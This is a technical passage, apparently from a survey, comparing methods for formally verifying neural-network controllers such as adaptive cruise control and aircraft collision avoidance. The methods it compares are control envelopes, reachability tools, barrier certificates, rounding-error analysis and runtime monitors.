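The experiment shows that these tools, as Teuber and colleagues used them, could not prove unlimited-time safety for this car. It is weaker evidence about the tools in general. Teuber and colleagues developed N³V and ran the comparison themselves, and other people's tools often need careful tuning. They used the tools from the 2022 ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verifying continuous and hybrid systems. The only benchmark has just two state variables, which suits N³V because its exact polynomial check slows down sharply with more inputs.

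The tools also started with different information. N³V had an envelope and an invariant from the dL proof, which a person had to write, and its 124 seconds exclude the work on the dL model. The closed-loop tools had only the equations and the network, except in the second experiment, where NNV also received an approximation of the invariant. According to the text, the closed-loop tools analyzed the original large network, while N³V's time is for the retrained one.

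The competition has its own cruise-control benchmark, and the same tools do well on it. In it, the front car brakes, both cars respond to commands with a delay, and the controller has five layers of 20 units. The tools must prove that the rear car keeps a safe distance for five seconds. In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues report that NNV proved this in 27 seconds. In 2026, JuliaReach needed half a second and CORA about three seconds. But the starting set is narrow, with each car's speed varying by only 0.2 and the rear car's position by 1. Teuber and colleagues did not try N³V on this version, and their envelope would not apply because it assumes that the front car drives at constant speed.

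### What reachability tools can solve in 2026

The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on neural-network controllers covers 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. The developers ran their own tools, and all tools used the same hardware. Some of the results for three of them were:

| Benchmark | Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
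|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | safe distance for 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle | reach a target within 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | reach a given altitude within 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | stay within limits for 1 s | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | avoid an obstacle and arrive after 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
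| Navigation, robust training | same | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft docking | obey a speed limit for 40 s | unknown | none reported | unknown |

The quadrotor has twelve state variables, far more than any system that Teuber and colleagues verified. CROWN-Reach took almost an hour because it split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA took 33 seconds using polynomial zonotopes.

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task. The developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. An engineer using reachability can therefore gain more by changing the training method than by changing the tool.

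The remaining failures have two main causes. One is the nonlinear speed limit in the docking benchmark, which depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. No tool has solved the full benchmark, though JuliaReach could prove it after halving the range of starting velocities. The other is a high rate of decisions. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole by moving a cart and makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, so a proof for ten seconds has to cover 500 control cycles. CORA succeeded only after reducing each starting range to 40 percent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original set.

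Progress has slowed, at least on these benchmarks. The set of solved instances hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and the largest improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. No benchmark controller has more than 1,000 units or five hidden layers.

The results also depend on how each tool models the control cycle. immrax models the network as adjusting its action continuously, and under that assumption the controller for a single pendulum misses its deadline. The other tools model the network as making a decision every 0.05 seconds, and they prove that the same controller meets the deadline.

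One benchmark uses small VerticalCAS networks, with five layers of 20 units. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the descending ownship, 25 seconds before the aircraft meet. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds, whatever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. CORA decides each case in well under a second, but only for pilots who always choose the middle acceleration or always choose the one that brings the aircraft closer together. It proves that these pilots keep the required separation for an initial descent of 19.5 ft/s and finds violations at 25.5 ft/s. A pilot who mixes the choices could receive different advisories later, so the proofs don't cover every permitted sequence of accelerations.

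### Where reachability is the better choice

Reachability needs less preparation than the envelope method. The engineer supplies the equations, the network, a starting set and a requirement, and doesn't have to find an invariant or prove anything by hand. This helps greatly with systems like the quadrotor, where deriving an envelope for twelve variables would be a research project.

Closed-loop reachability can also prove that a system reaches its goal on time. For example, the unicycle has to reach its target within ten seconds, and the navigation robot has to be in its goal region after six. Staying within a control envelope doesn't guarantee this. JuliaReach had to split the unicycle's starting set into 21 pieces because the vehicle reaches the target only at the last moment, which left little room for error.

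A time-bounded proof is enough for a manoeuvre that ends, such as parking or landing, if it covers the whole manoeuvre and the final states are safe to stop in.

Closed-loop reachability can verify safe networks that leave their control envelope, because it considers only states reachable from the starting set and accounts for later corrections. Julian and Kochenderfer could therefore include the "clear of conflict" advisory in their proof for aircraft, whereas Teuber and colleagues had to ignore it.

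When a system is unsafe, reachability tools can also provide more useful evidence than N³V. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the requirement, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed error bounds to rule out rounding error as the cause. For the benchmark's airplane controller, JuliaReach found a violation within seven control cycles. N³V reports a forbidden action, so the engineer still has to find out whether it leads to a crash.

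### Calculating backwards from the crash

The tools described so far calculate forwards from a chosen set of starting states to check whether that set is safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that a tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state that leads to them. This backward calculation shows which starting states are safe.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a backward method, to neural-network controllers. The method assigns a value to each state. For the car, this is the smallest distance to the front car during the trip if the controller makes the best possible choices. A state is safe if its value is positive. While the car is closing in, the best choice is full braking, and over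 a long enough trip the value is p − v²/(2B), which is the safety margin divided by 2B. The method can therefore compute numerically the condition that a person had to suggest for the dL proof.

For a fixed network, Lin and colleagues replace the best control input with the worst one within bounds on the network's output. The method handles general nonlinear equations and avoids the errors from zonotopes and similar sets, but loose bounds on the network still make it too conservative. It usually stores values on a grid, so with 100 grid points per variable, the two-variable car model needs 10,000 values and a six-variable system needs a trillion.

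### Returning to the starting set

A reachability proof can also establish safety for unlimited time. If all trajectories are back inside the starting set after some number of cycles, and none reached an unsafe state on the way, the same proof covers every later period.

Suppose a controller keeps the car at a distance of 20 by choosing a = −2v − (p − 20). The distance p starts between 19 and 21, and the relative velocity v starts between −1 and 1. After 12 cycles, the distance is always between 19.02 and 20.98 and the velocity between −0.45 and 0.45, so the exact reachable set fits inside the starting set. Since the distance also never falls below 18 in between, the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. A tool that uses boxes can't find this proof because its box allows distances from about 12 to 28 after 12 cycles.

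*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports a similar contrast. Starting positions ranged from −9 to 9 metres and starting angles from −10 to 10 degrees. When the controller was modelled as making decisions at a fixed rate, the computed sets grew rapidly as that rate increased. With continuous control, they shrank to a small region and stayed there. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for aircraft also covers unlimited time because the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

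Closed-loop reachability works best when the controller pulls the system strongly towards a target, because the reachable sets then shrink faster than the approximation errors grow. It fails on the full cruise-control invariant. Even full braking doesn't move the car away from the edge of this invariant, so any approximation error there pushes the computed set outside the invariant. An engineer can instead prove that a smaller set is invariant, but this excludes some safe starting states.

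No general algorithm can decide whether a neural-network control system will ever reach an unsafe state over unlimited time. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) points out that a recurrent neural network can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple model of computation that is as powerful as any computer. A ReLU network in a control loop can behave like a recurrent network because its output affects its next input. Reachability can therefore be as hard to decide as whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

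*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) looks for sets of states to which some permitted action can always return the system. It divides the state space into boxes and searches, for each box, for a single action that brings every state in the box back to a target set. The neural network here models the physics, and the controller has not been chosen, so the result is closer to a control envelope than to a proof about a given controller.

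### Learned barrier certificates

For a controller that acts once per cycle, a barrier certificate is a function h of the state that is positive in every initial state, is zero or negative in every unsafe state, and, if it is positive when a cycle begins, stays positive throughout that cycle.

A learned certificate serves the same purpose as the loop invariant in a dL proof, but it usually applies to one network. After retraining, the engineer has to check the certificate again and may need a new one. The cruise-control invariant works for every network that stays within the envelope.

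For the single-unit controller a = max(0, −2v − p), the function h = 4p + 3v works as a certificate as long as the car is not moving away and p is at most 60, so that the output never exceeds 100. When the controller brakes, one cycle multiplies h by exactly 0.92, so h stays positive. When it coasts, p is at least −2v, so the car is far enough away for its speed that h stays positive. Since the relative velocity v never becomes positive, a positive h implies a positive distance. The box with p around 50 and v around −60 satisfies these conditions, so all trips from it are safe for unlimited time, although the box-based tool failed after 1.4 seconds.

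For larger networks, h is itself a trained network. Training only approximates the conditions, and small errors matter. Suppose training produces 4p + 2.9v instead. This function is zero at p = 29 and v = −40 and falls to −0.19 one cycle later, so just inside the boundary it is positive before a cycle and negative afterwards. The cars touch after almost five seconds, so this failure reveals a real danger. But 4p + 5v also fails, for example near p = 25 and v = −20, even though the car is safe from there. A failed certificate doesn't show whether the controller or the certificate is at fault.

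A network verifier must check the conditions over the entire region. In discrete time, this requires the state after one cycle. In continuous time, the verifier must show that h does not fall below zero along the differential equation, which involves multiplying the slope of h by the rate of change of the state and is usually nonlinear. According to Teuber and colleagues, related work on unlimited-time safety had not gone beyond 30 units in similar settings by 2024. They suggest using N³V for these checks but have not tested it.

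α,β-CROWN's success on the cersyve benchmark in 2025 is more encouraging. But the certificates in that benchmark already existed, so the result says little about how often training produces a valid one. Lin and colleagues still list the construction of barrier functions as a main difficulty in 2025, along with ensuring that a suitable action exists in every state.

### Choosing a method

If a proved envelope exists and the network has few inputs, checking the network against the envelope gives the strongest result for the least additional work. This approach also suits networks that engineers expect to retrain often, because the proof about the physics remains valid after retraining. Without an envelope, reachability is the natural first choice, especially for a task that must finish within a fixed time. If the system must run indefinitely, the engineer can then check whether the reachable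 sets return to the starting set, and train a barrier certificate if they don't.

The methods can also work together. For instance, a reachability tool can analyze the trajectories that start in N³V's counterexample regions and show which violations of a conservative envelope do not lead to an unsafe state within a given time.

| Method | What it needs | What it proves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
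| Envelope and network check | a proved envelope; a ReLU network with few inputs | safety for unlimited time from every state in the invariant, within the checked ranges | rejects safe networks that leave the envelope |
| Forward reachability | equations, a starting set and a time limit | safety or arrival within the time limit | "unknown" when the computed sets grow too large |
| Reachability with return to the starting set | a starting set to which the controller brings the system back | safety for unlimited time from that set | approximation errors keep the computed set from fitting back inside |
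| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | few state variables; bounds on the network's output | which starting states are safe within the time limit | too much computation with many variables; loose bounds reject safe states |
| Learned barrier certificate | a trained function and a verifier for its conditions | safety for unlimited time of one network, from the certified region | training finds no valid function, or the verifier can't check it |

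## Allowing for rounding, sensor and actuator errors

The safety guarantee from a proved envelope and a checked network assumes that the car's computer calculates with exact real numbers, its sensors report the true p and v, and its brakes deliver exactly the acceleration the network outputs. On a real car, the calculations, measurements and braking all have small errors.

A proof about a network's exact outputs doesn't automatically apply to the rounded ones. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the order and precision of the computer's floating-point operations. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An ordinary controller is unlikely to react to rounding so strongly, but a safety proof has to rule it out. (A verifier can also make rounding errors in its own calculations, which is a separate problem.)

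In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert extended VerSAILLE to cover rounding, sensor and actuator errors. They found that the control envelope is often the first obstacle, because it can be safe in exact arithmetic without tolerating any error.

### A robot that can only move towards a wall

Their introductory example is a robot at distance p from a wall. In each control cycle it chooses a velocity v ≥ 0 towards the wall and keeps it for at most T seconds. The envelope permits every v with p − Tv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic this is safe, because the robot can reach the wall by the end of the cycle but not pass it, and p = 0 counts as safe.

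At p = 0, the only permitted velocity is zero. If the motor turns slightly anyway, the robot pushes into the wall. Stopping earlier only delays this, because the robot can't back away. Suppose T is one second and the robot stops at a distance of 0.1. If its actual velocity is 0.01 instead of zero in every cycle, it pushes into the wall in the eleventh second.

The envelope therefore has to permit backward motion, up to a speed of Vmax. If δ is the largest possible error, the controller can choose v = −δ at the wall. The actual velocity is then between −2δ and 0, so the robot stays where it is or backs off. This requires 2δ ≤ Vmax, the condition under which Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove the new envelope robust. If a second wall stands at a distance W from the first, the errors must also satisfy 2δT ≤ W, because the robot's possible positions after one cycle span a distance of 2δT and all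 of them have to fit between the walls.

### The same fault in the cruise-control envelope

The cruise-control car can already move in both directions relative to the front car, but its envelope has a similar fault. From the section on the envelope proof, the margin after one cycle with acceleration a is

m + T(B − a)(2v + aT)

At p = 5 and v = −31, the margin m is 1000 − 961 = 39. With B = 100 and T = 0.1, the margin after the cycle is

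−581 + 7.2a − 0.01a²

This is positive for a above 92.6, so the envelope permits accelerations from there up to 100. A network that chooses 96.3, in the middle of this range, can tolerate an error of 3.7 in either direction. Closer to the front car, the range shrinks:

| Distance p, at v = −31 | Margin m | Permitted accelerations | Largest error with a permitted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 239 | above 57.5, up to 100 | 21.2 |
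| 5 | 39 | above 92.6, up to 100 | 3.7 |
| 4.85 | 9 | above 98.3, up to 100 | 0.9 |
| 4.81 | 1 | above 99.8, up to 100 | 0.1 |

The range shrinks to a = B as the margin approaches zero, so for any fixed error, some states inside the invariant have no safe choice. At p = 4.81, for example, exact full braking stops the car 0.005 behind the front car. If the brakes deliver 99 instead of 100 for a single cycle, the margin falls from 1 to −4.2, and the car crashes even if the brakes work perfectly afterwards.

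The envelope from Teuber and colleagues treats a state as safe if braking at exactly full strength avoids a crash. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert point out that such exact braking is unrealistic with finite precision, so they revised the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust in KeYmaera X.

One way to make such a revision is to plan with weaker brakes than the car has. Suppose the error is at most 1. A command of 99 then results in an acceleration between 98 and 100, so the invariant should require only braking at 98:

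p > 0 ∧ (v ≥ 0 ∨ 2·98·p > v²)

While the car is closing in, any acceleration from 98 to 100 keeps 2·98·p − v² from falling, by the same calculation as for the original margin. The controller can therefore always command 99. The case v ≥ 0 is necessary because braking harder than 98 can violate 196p > v² once the cars are moving apart. For example, a car that starts at p = 0.001 with v = 0 and brakes at 100 for one cycle reaches p = 0.501 with v = 10, where 196p is 98.2 and v² is 100, although the car is in no danger.

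With the repair, the car needs about 2 percent more distance, for example 4.90 instead of 4.81 at v = −31. Unlike the robot, the car can solve the problem by braking earlier, because commands of 99 leave it some braking strength to make up for the error.

### Robustness as a game

To find such faults systematically, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert define robustness as a game in differential game logic, the two-player extension of dL. The controller, called Demon, picks an action that the envelope permits, and an adversary, called Angel, picks the errors and the environment's behavior. The envelope is robust if the controller can keep the system safe in every cycle, whatever the adversary does.

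The engineer describes the errors with two short hybrid programs. One runs before the controller and changes what it measures, and the other runs afterwards and changes its action. For a robot whose position sensor is off by at most δp and whose velocity is off by at most δv, they are

- before: p_true := p; e := ∗; ?(|e| ≤ δp); p := p + e
- after: p := p_true; d := ∗; ?(|d| ≤ δv); v := v + d

The second program restores the true position, since a wrong measurement doesn't move the robot. The error d can represent rounding in the network, motor inaccuracy, or their sum.

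Ordinary safety requires every action in the envelope to be safe, while robustness requires only that the envelope contain at least one action that remains safe under every error. This is enough because the envelope is meant to be a target the network can achieve, not the final controller.

Deciding a game with unlimited rounds is impossible in general, so the paper provides a condition on a single cycle. Write x for the true state and y for the measured one, a for the chosen action and a′ for the action after the error. The condition is that for every x and y there is an a such that for every a′,

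ζs(x) ∧ sensor(x, y) → ζc(y, a) ∧ (actuator(a, a′) → ζc(x, a′))

Here ζs is the loop invariant and ζc is the controller monitor, as before. The formulas "sensor" and "actuator" define which errors are possible. The condition requires that, whatever state the sensor reports, the envelope permits some action for that state that is still permitted in the true state after any actuation error. The condition contains only real arithmetic, so quantifier elimination can decide it.

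The condition implies robustness because a′, the action that reaches the physical system, is always one that the original envelope permits. The old proof therefore still shows that the cycle preserves the invariant. For cruise control without sensor errors, the condition requires the permitted range to contain an interval of width 2δ in every state of the invariant, but the table above shows that some states have no such interval.

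If the condition fails, the envelope may still be robust, because the counterexample could be a state that no trip reaches. A stronger invariant might exclude that state. In the cruise-control model, the invariant is also the initial condition, so a trip can start in any counterexample, and a failed condition means that the envelope is not robust.

If all errors are zero, the condition reduces to requiring that some action is available in every state of the invariant, a requirement that the coasting-only envelope failed.

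### Checking the network with the errors included

A robust envelope leaves room for a safe network, but the network must also use that room. The check from VerSAILLE becomes

ζs(x) ∧ sensor(x, y) ∧ a = g(y) ∧ actuator(a, a′) → ζc(x, a′)

where g is the network. It reads the measured state, while the monitor judges the resulting action in the true state. With only an output error for the car, this is

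ζs ∧ −δ ≤ e ≤ δ → ζc, with a⁺ = g(p, v) + e

A counterexample now consists of a state and an error. For example, in the version planned with brakes of 98, the actual acceleration at p = 5 and v = −25 must exceed 23.5. To guarantee this despite errors of up to 1, the network must output more than 24.5. Its output must also be at most 99, so that an error can't push the acceleration above the assumed maximum of 100.

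Sensor errors can also make the check accept an action that violates the envelope in the true state. Suppose the car measures p = 5 and v = −31, but the true distance is 4.9. The original envelope requires braking of at least 92.6 in the measured state and at least 96.4 in the true state, so it permits braking at 94 only in the measured state.

The check on the envelope should come first. Otherwise, if the network fails, the engineer can't tell whether to retrain it or change the model. For example, retraining wouldn't help the one-directional robot, which would fail with any controller.

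For the robot that can move both ways, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert test a controller given by a simple formula instead of a network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10)

With M = 10 and T = 1, the controller is safe in exact arithmetic because the velocity is zero at the wall and never exceeds p elsewhere. With M = 9.5, the paper proves that the controller is safe for sensor errors and velocity errors of up to 0.25 each, at distances from 0 to 100. Lowering M by 0.5 reduces every velocity by 0.5, which exactly compensates for a distance that reads 0.25 too high and a velocity that is 0.25 too fast. The robot then settles about 0.53 from the wall and backs away if it gets closer.

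*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) applies a similar idea in control theory to networks that imitate a model predictive controller, which repeatedly computes an optimal plan for the near future. The engineer designs the controller to tolerate a given error, then certifies that the network deviates from it by no more than that error. If the bound holds along the whole trajectory, the controller's guarantees of safety and stability carry over to the network. For random disturbances, the final guarantee is probabilistic. In VerSAILLE, the network can choose any action the envelope allows, because it doesn't imitate a particular controller.

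### From a proved error bound to a circuit

The remaining step is to build a version of the network whose rounding errors stay within the proved bound. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with a fixed position for the binary point. It needs only integer operations and bit shifts, so it suits small, cheap processors. With 8 digits after the binary point, cutting off the rest causes an error of at most 1/256, or about 0.004. But a unit in the car's network adds up 64 products, so cutting off digits in each one can put the sum off by up to 0.25, and the next layer multiplies this error by its own weights.

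One could instead verify the rounded network directly, but that problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that it is no harder than this for fixed-point numbers and for floating-point numbers whose exponent has a fixed width. The existing tools for rounded networks work with individual bits and don't accept the polynomial conditions over real numbers that VerSAILLE needs. Bounding the rounding error separately lets N³V keep working with the exact network.

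The program Daisy chooses the number formats. It starts with very short formats and lengthens them all equally until the error bound is small enough. Then it tries shortening the formats for groups of variables, and keeps the solution it finds with the lowest estimated circuit area. It computes the error bound from ranges guaranteed to contain the true values, so the bound doesn't depend on test inputs.

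Daisy produces C++ code, which the Xilinx Vivado tools compile for an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Daisy can't process matrices or loops, so the researchers first write out every multiplication in the network separately. After Daisy chooses the formats, they put the loops back, because the code without loops could be too much for the Xilinx compiler to handle.

The robot's formula can be calculated faster when the allowed error is known. With 32-bit numbers throughout, the worst rounding error is 0.00000537 and each calculation takes 68 clock cycles. The proof allows an error of up to 0.25, which is over 40,000 times larger. Daisy can therefore use 17 bits or fewer for every variable, and the calculation takes 30 cycles.

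Earlier work also accounted for rounding when designing controllers. *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* describes a method for physical systems with linear differential equations. It generates a stabilising controller, checks its safety with finite-precision arithmetic, and uses any counterexample to generate a better one. Unlike the approach here, it designs the controller rather than starting with an existing network.

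### Results for cars and aircraft

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert applied the complete method to four networks. Two control the car, and two are the VerticalCAS networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". N³V had already certified both VerticalCAS networks for exact arithmetic.

| Network | Error bound | Check without errors | Check with errors | Time to generate the code | Uniform width | Clock cycles |
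|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, any acceleration | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 32 bits | 567 |
| Car, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 32 bits | 579 |
| Do not climb | 25⁻³ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 42 bits | 655 |
| Do not descend | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 42 bits | 656 |

The bound for the aircraft networks is 0.000064 if 25⁻³ means a power of 25. That is an unusual way to write a bound, so 25⁻³ may be a misprint.

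The network in the first row has 256 ReLU units and more than 12,000 weights and other constants. It comes from the 2024 work and, judging by the running time, is probably the retrained network. If so, the car still needs the fallback controller at very short distances, although the description of the new experiment omits this. The fallback's braking must then allow for errors too.

Its error bound of 1.0 is one percent of full braking, but Daisy uses all of it for rounding. The guarantee for the generated code therefore holds only if the brakes are exact. To allow for inaccurate brakes, an engineer has to divide the bound, for example into 0.5 for rounding and 0.5 for the brakes. This should require little extra precision, since each additional binary digit halves the rounding error.

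The second car network computes a score for full braking, coasting and full acceleration towards the front car, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Any rounding error, however small, can change the decision on some inputs, because two scores can be almost equal. If each score can be off by up to 0.01, the order of two scores is uncertain when they differ by less than 0.02. The proof has to show that both actions are safe in every such state.

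If the error applies only to the scores, as Daisy's use of the bound suggests, this result also assumes that the brakes deliver exactly what the network selects. The network may correctly select "full braking" despite rounding, but the proof doesn't cover brakes that then deliver only 99. The aircraft envelope is less sensitive to such errors because it already allows the pilot to choose any acceleration that complies with the advisory. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert say their results show that the original aircraft envelope has limited robustness, but they checked only two of the nine networks.

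Including the errors barely changed the verification time for the second car network, but the check of the first took 4.6 times as long. The researchers suspect that its more complicated specification leads to more queries for nnenum. They conclude that errors add no significant overhead, which understates the slowdown for the first network, though nine minutes is still practical.

Mixing number formats saved much less for the car and aircraft than for the robot. The first car network uses 31 and 32 bits, which saves 3.7 percent of its bits but doesn't make it faster. The second uses between 29 and 32 bits and is 0.7 percent faster. The aircraft networks save 5 to 6 percent of their bits, with no change in speed. Even uniform formats are fast enough. The cycle counts come from the compiler, not from measurements on a physical chip, but at 100 million cycles per second, 567 cycles would take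 less than 6 microseconds, and the car has 0.1 seconds for each decision. The main benefit of the last step is therefore the guaranteed error bound.

### Large sensor errors, delays and cameras

All three case studies include errors only in the network's output. The method can handle sensor errors, as the robot example shows, but nobody has yet reported how well it handles them for the car or aircraft networks.

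For the car, sensor error would probably be a problem for the network rather than the envelope. A controller that always brakes doesn't need to know the distance, so the repaired envelope always contains a safe action, even with a very bad sensor. But a useful network would have to act as if the car were in the most dangerous state consistent with each measurement. At a measured distance of 6.8 and v = −31, a network with a perfect sensor has to brake at just over 32. If the distance can be wrong by 2, the car may already be at the edge of the invariant, and the network has to brake at almost 100. With larger errors, the car would have to stay so far behind that cruise control would be pointless.

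Delays don't fit into the method as it stands. The two programs that describe the errors can't contain differential equations, so no time can pass in them. Suppose the car at p = 5 and v = −31 needs to brake fully, but the brakes respond 0.05 seconds late. By then, the distance has fallen to 3.45, but the car needs 4.81 to stop. Treating the delay as an error in the acceleration would require a bound of at least 100, which no envelope for this car could tolerate. The engineer has to include the delay in the equations of motion and prove a new envelope. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues name uncertain timing and imperfect perception as practical limitations of autonomous systems in general.

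Perception is the harder of the two if a car estimates p and v from camera images. Lin and colleagues study camera-based controllers, including one that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. They model the image-processing system's output as the true state plus a bounded error. They argue that one can always choose a large enough bound, but that a larger bound makes the analysis more conservative. They leave more detailed models of cameras and image processing to future work, and their guarantees cover only a limited time.

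They also report that if the error bound is too large, a suitable barrier function that accounts for measurement errors may similarly not exist. A smaller bound makes the proof easier, but someone has to justify it. For rounding, Daisy can calculate the bound from the network's weights and the number formats. For a camera, engineers have to estimate it from tests. A bound that held in every test may still fail in fog or when a tunnel blocks the GPS signal that the system uses to correct its estimate.

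## Checking at run time that the system matches the model

The error bounds in the last section extend the guarantee to small, known inaccuracies. They don't cover a wet road, a front car that brakes, or a sign error in an equation. If the real system does not fit the model, "all bets are off", as Mitsch and Platzer wrote in the 2014 version of their ModelPlex paper. No proof about the model can rule out such a mismatch, so an onboard computer has to compare the model with the real system during the trip.

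### Two monitors

ModelPlex can derive two kinds of monitor from a dL model. The controller monitor ζc runs on board between the controller and the actuators, and tests each decision before it takes effect. The model monitor tests the motion afterwards. It is true if the model's equations could have produced the change the sensors measured.

For the cruise-control car, let c⁺ be the time since the last decision, and let p⁺ and v⁺ be the new measurements. The part of the model monitor that concerns the motion is

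0 ≤ c⁺ ≤ T ∧ v⁺ = v + a·c⁺ ∧ p⁺ = p + v·c⁺ + a·(c⁺)²/2

Suppose the controller commands braking at 100 from p = 13 and v = −50 on the wet road from the section on the envelope proof, where the brakes achieve only 80. After 0.1 seconds, the model predicts a distance of 8.5 and a velocity of −40. The sensors measure 8.4 and −42, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The controller monitor doesn't, because full braking was permitted. On a dry road, the single-unit controller brakes at 87 in the same state, where the envelope requires more than 89.0, so the controller monitor raises an alarm. The model monitor doesn't, because the car moves exactly as the equations predict, even though it hits the front car.

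The model monitor also detects when the front car brakes or when the computer takes longer than T to decide. If the real system follows v′ = −a instead of v′ = a, the monitor detects the mismatch in the first cycle of braking.

However, the alarm can come too late. In the wet-road example, the car needs a distance of 11.0 to stop when the alarm sounds and has only 8.4. The monitor could not have detected the weak brakes earlier, because it checks only the car's actual motion, while the invariant depends on how hard the car can brake. At p = 50 and v = −60, for example, the single-unit controller brakes at 70, which the wet brakes can deliver, so the motion fits the model. An engineer could have the car brake briefly at full strength while the distance is still large. Doing this at p = 50 and v = −60 would reveal the fault while the car still has room to stop, since even the weak brakes need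 a distance of only 22.5.

The equations in the monitor also need a tolerance, since sensor noise would otherwise trigger an alarm in nearly every cycle. For the envelope that allows for an acceleration error of up to 1, the velocity may differ from the prediction by up to 0.1 after a full cycle, and the distance by up to 0.005. The sensors would have to be more accurate than that to distinguish a permitted error from a larger one. A patent application, *Runtime Model Validation for Partially-Observable Hybrid Systems* (2020), describes monitors that give provable guarantees despite uncertain sensors and inaccurate actuators, together with fallback controllers.

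### What must happen after an alarm

When the controller monitor raises an alarm, the system discards the network's decision and uses a permitted one, such as full braking. The car is still inside the invariant and the physics still matches the model, so the guarantee holds throughout.

An alarm from the model monitor is more serious, because the proof that the fallback is safe relies on the same model of the physics. If the deviation was brief, such as one caused by a bump in the road, the car can check whether it is still inside the invariant. If it is, the guarantee applies again, as long as the motion fits the model from then on.

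If the deviation continues, the car needs a different model. If the cause is weak brakes, the car can put B = 80 into the invariant and the controller monitor without a new proof, provided the current state satisfies 160p > v². But an earlier check of the network with B = 100 no longer applies, so the car has to monitor every decision from then on. The model has no variable for a braking front car, so in that case the car can only brake or hand over to a driver, without a guarantee.

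### Justified Speculative Control

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trying out actions, including bad ones, which is dangerous outside a simulator. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used both monitors to make this safe. Their method, Justified Speculative Control, works as follows in each control cycle:

1. The model monitor tests whether the last observed motion fits the model.
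2. If it does, the agent may choose only among actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action. It stops pursuing its usual goal and tries to learn how to get back to a part of the state space that the model describes.

The first two steps are the "justified" part. Fulton and Platzer prove that the safety guarantee carries over to the learning agent as long as reality fits the model. In a simple adaptive cruise control model, their agents also kept the performance benefits of reinforcement learning.

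The third step is speculative. Outside the model, no proof supports the permitted actions, so restricting the agent to them would have no justification. But nothing guarantees that the agent will return to conditions the model describes, and sometimes it can't. If the model assumes a dry road and the road is wet, for example, no choice of acceleration will correct the mismatch. In a follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer call proofs for a single well-modelled environment "necessary but not sufficient" for safe reinforcement learning.

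The same method can also shield a trained network while it is in use. If the network ranks several actions, shielding differs from using a monitor with a fixed fallback. Suppose a network gives acceleration a probability of 50 percent, coasting 40 percent and braking 10 percent, and the monitor forbids only acceleration. A monitor with a braking fallback makes the car brake, while the shield selects coasting, the most probable permitted action.

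### Checking the network beforehand or during the trip

A shield or monitor only needs the network's inputs and outputs, so the network can have any size or architecture. But the system needs a safe alternative in every state and may have to use it often. The network's training also did not cover these interruptions.

A controller verified before deployment needs no fallback and no monitor for its decisions. This suits systems in which no single action is always safe. Prebet and colleagues add that verification can uncover faults that never appear in a simulator. However, the verification takes a long time to compute, which limits the size of the network. A verified network still needs the model monitor, because both proofs assume the same physics.

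Other methods fall in between. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks a learned barrier certificate during operation, but only for the states the system could reach in the near future. At regular intervals, a program computes a region that contains all these states, and a verifier checks the certificate there. Each check must finish within one interval, and the program must look ahead for as long as the system needs to reach safety, plus two intervals. If the cruise-control car is closing in at 50, it needs 0.5 seconds of full braking to stop, so with a check every 0.1 seconds the program must look 0.7 seconds ahead.

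Checking along one trajectory might take about 100 grid points, while checking over four variables takes 100 million. The actual saving is smaller because the future trajectory is uncertain and the verifier has to check a region around it. Henzinger and colleagues tested the approach on a satellite approaching another spacecraft and found little overhead. Their monitor doesn't need access to the controller, but it needs a fail-safe to trigger when a check fails.

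### A highway model with one other car

Prebet and colleagues compared monitoring, shielding and prior verification on a highway case study that the ABZ 2025 conference had set as a challenge. Their dL model describes two cars on a single lane, with the controlled car either behind or ahead of the other.

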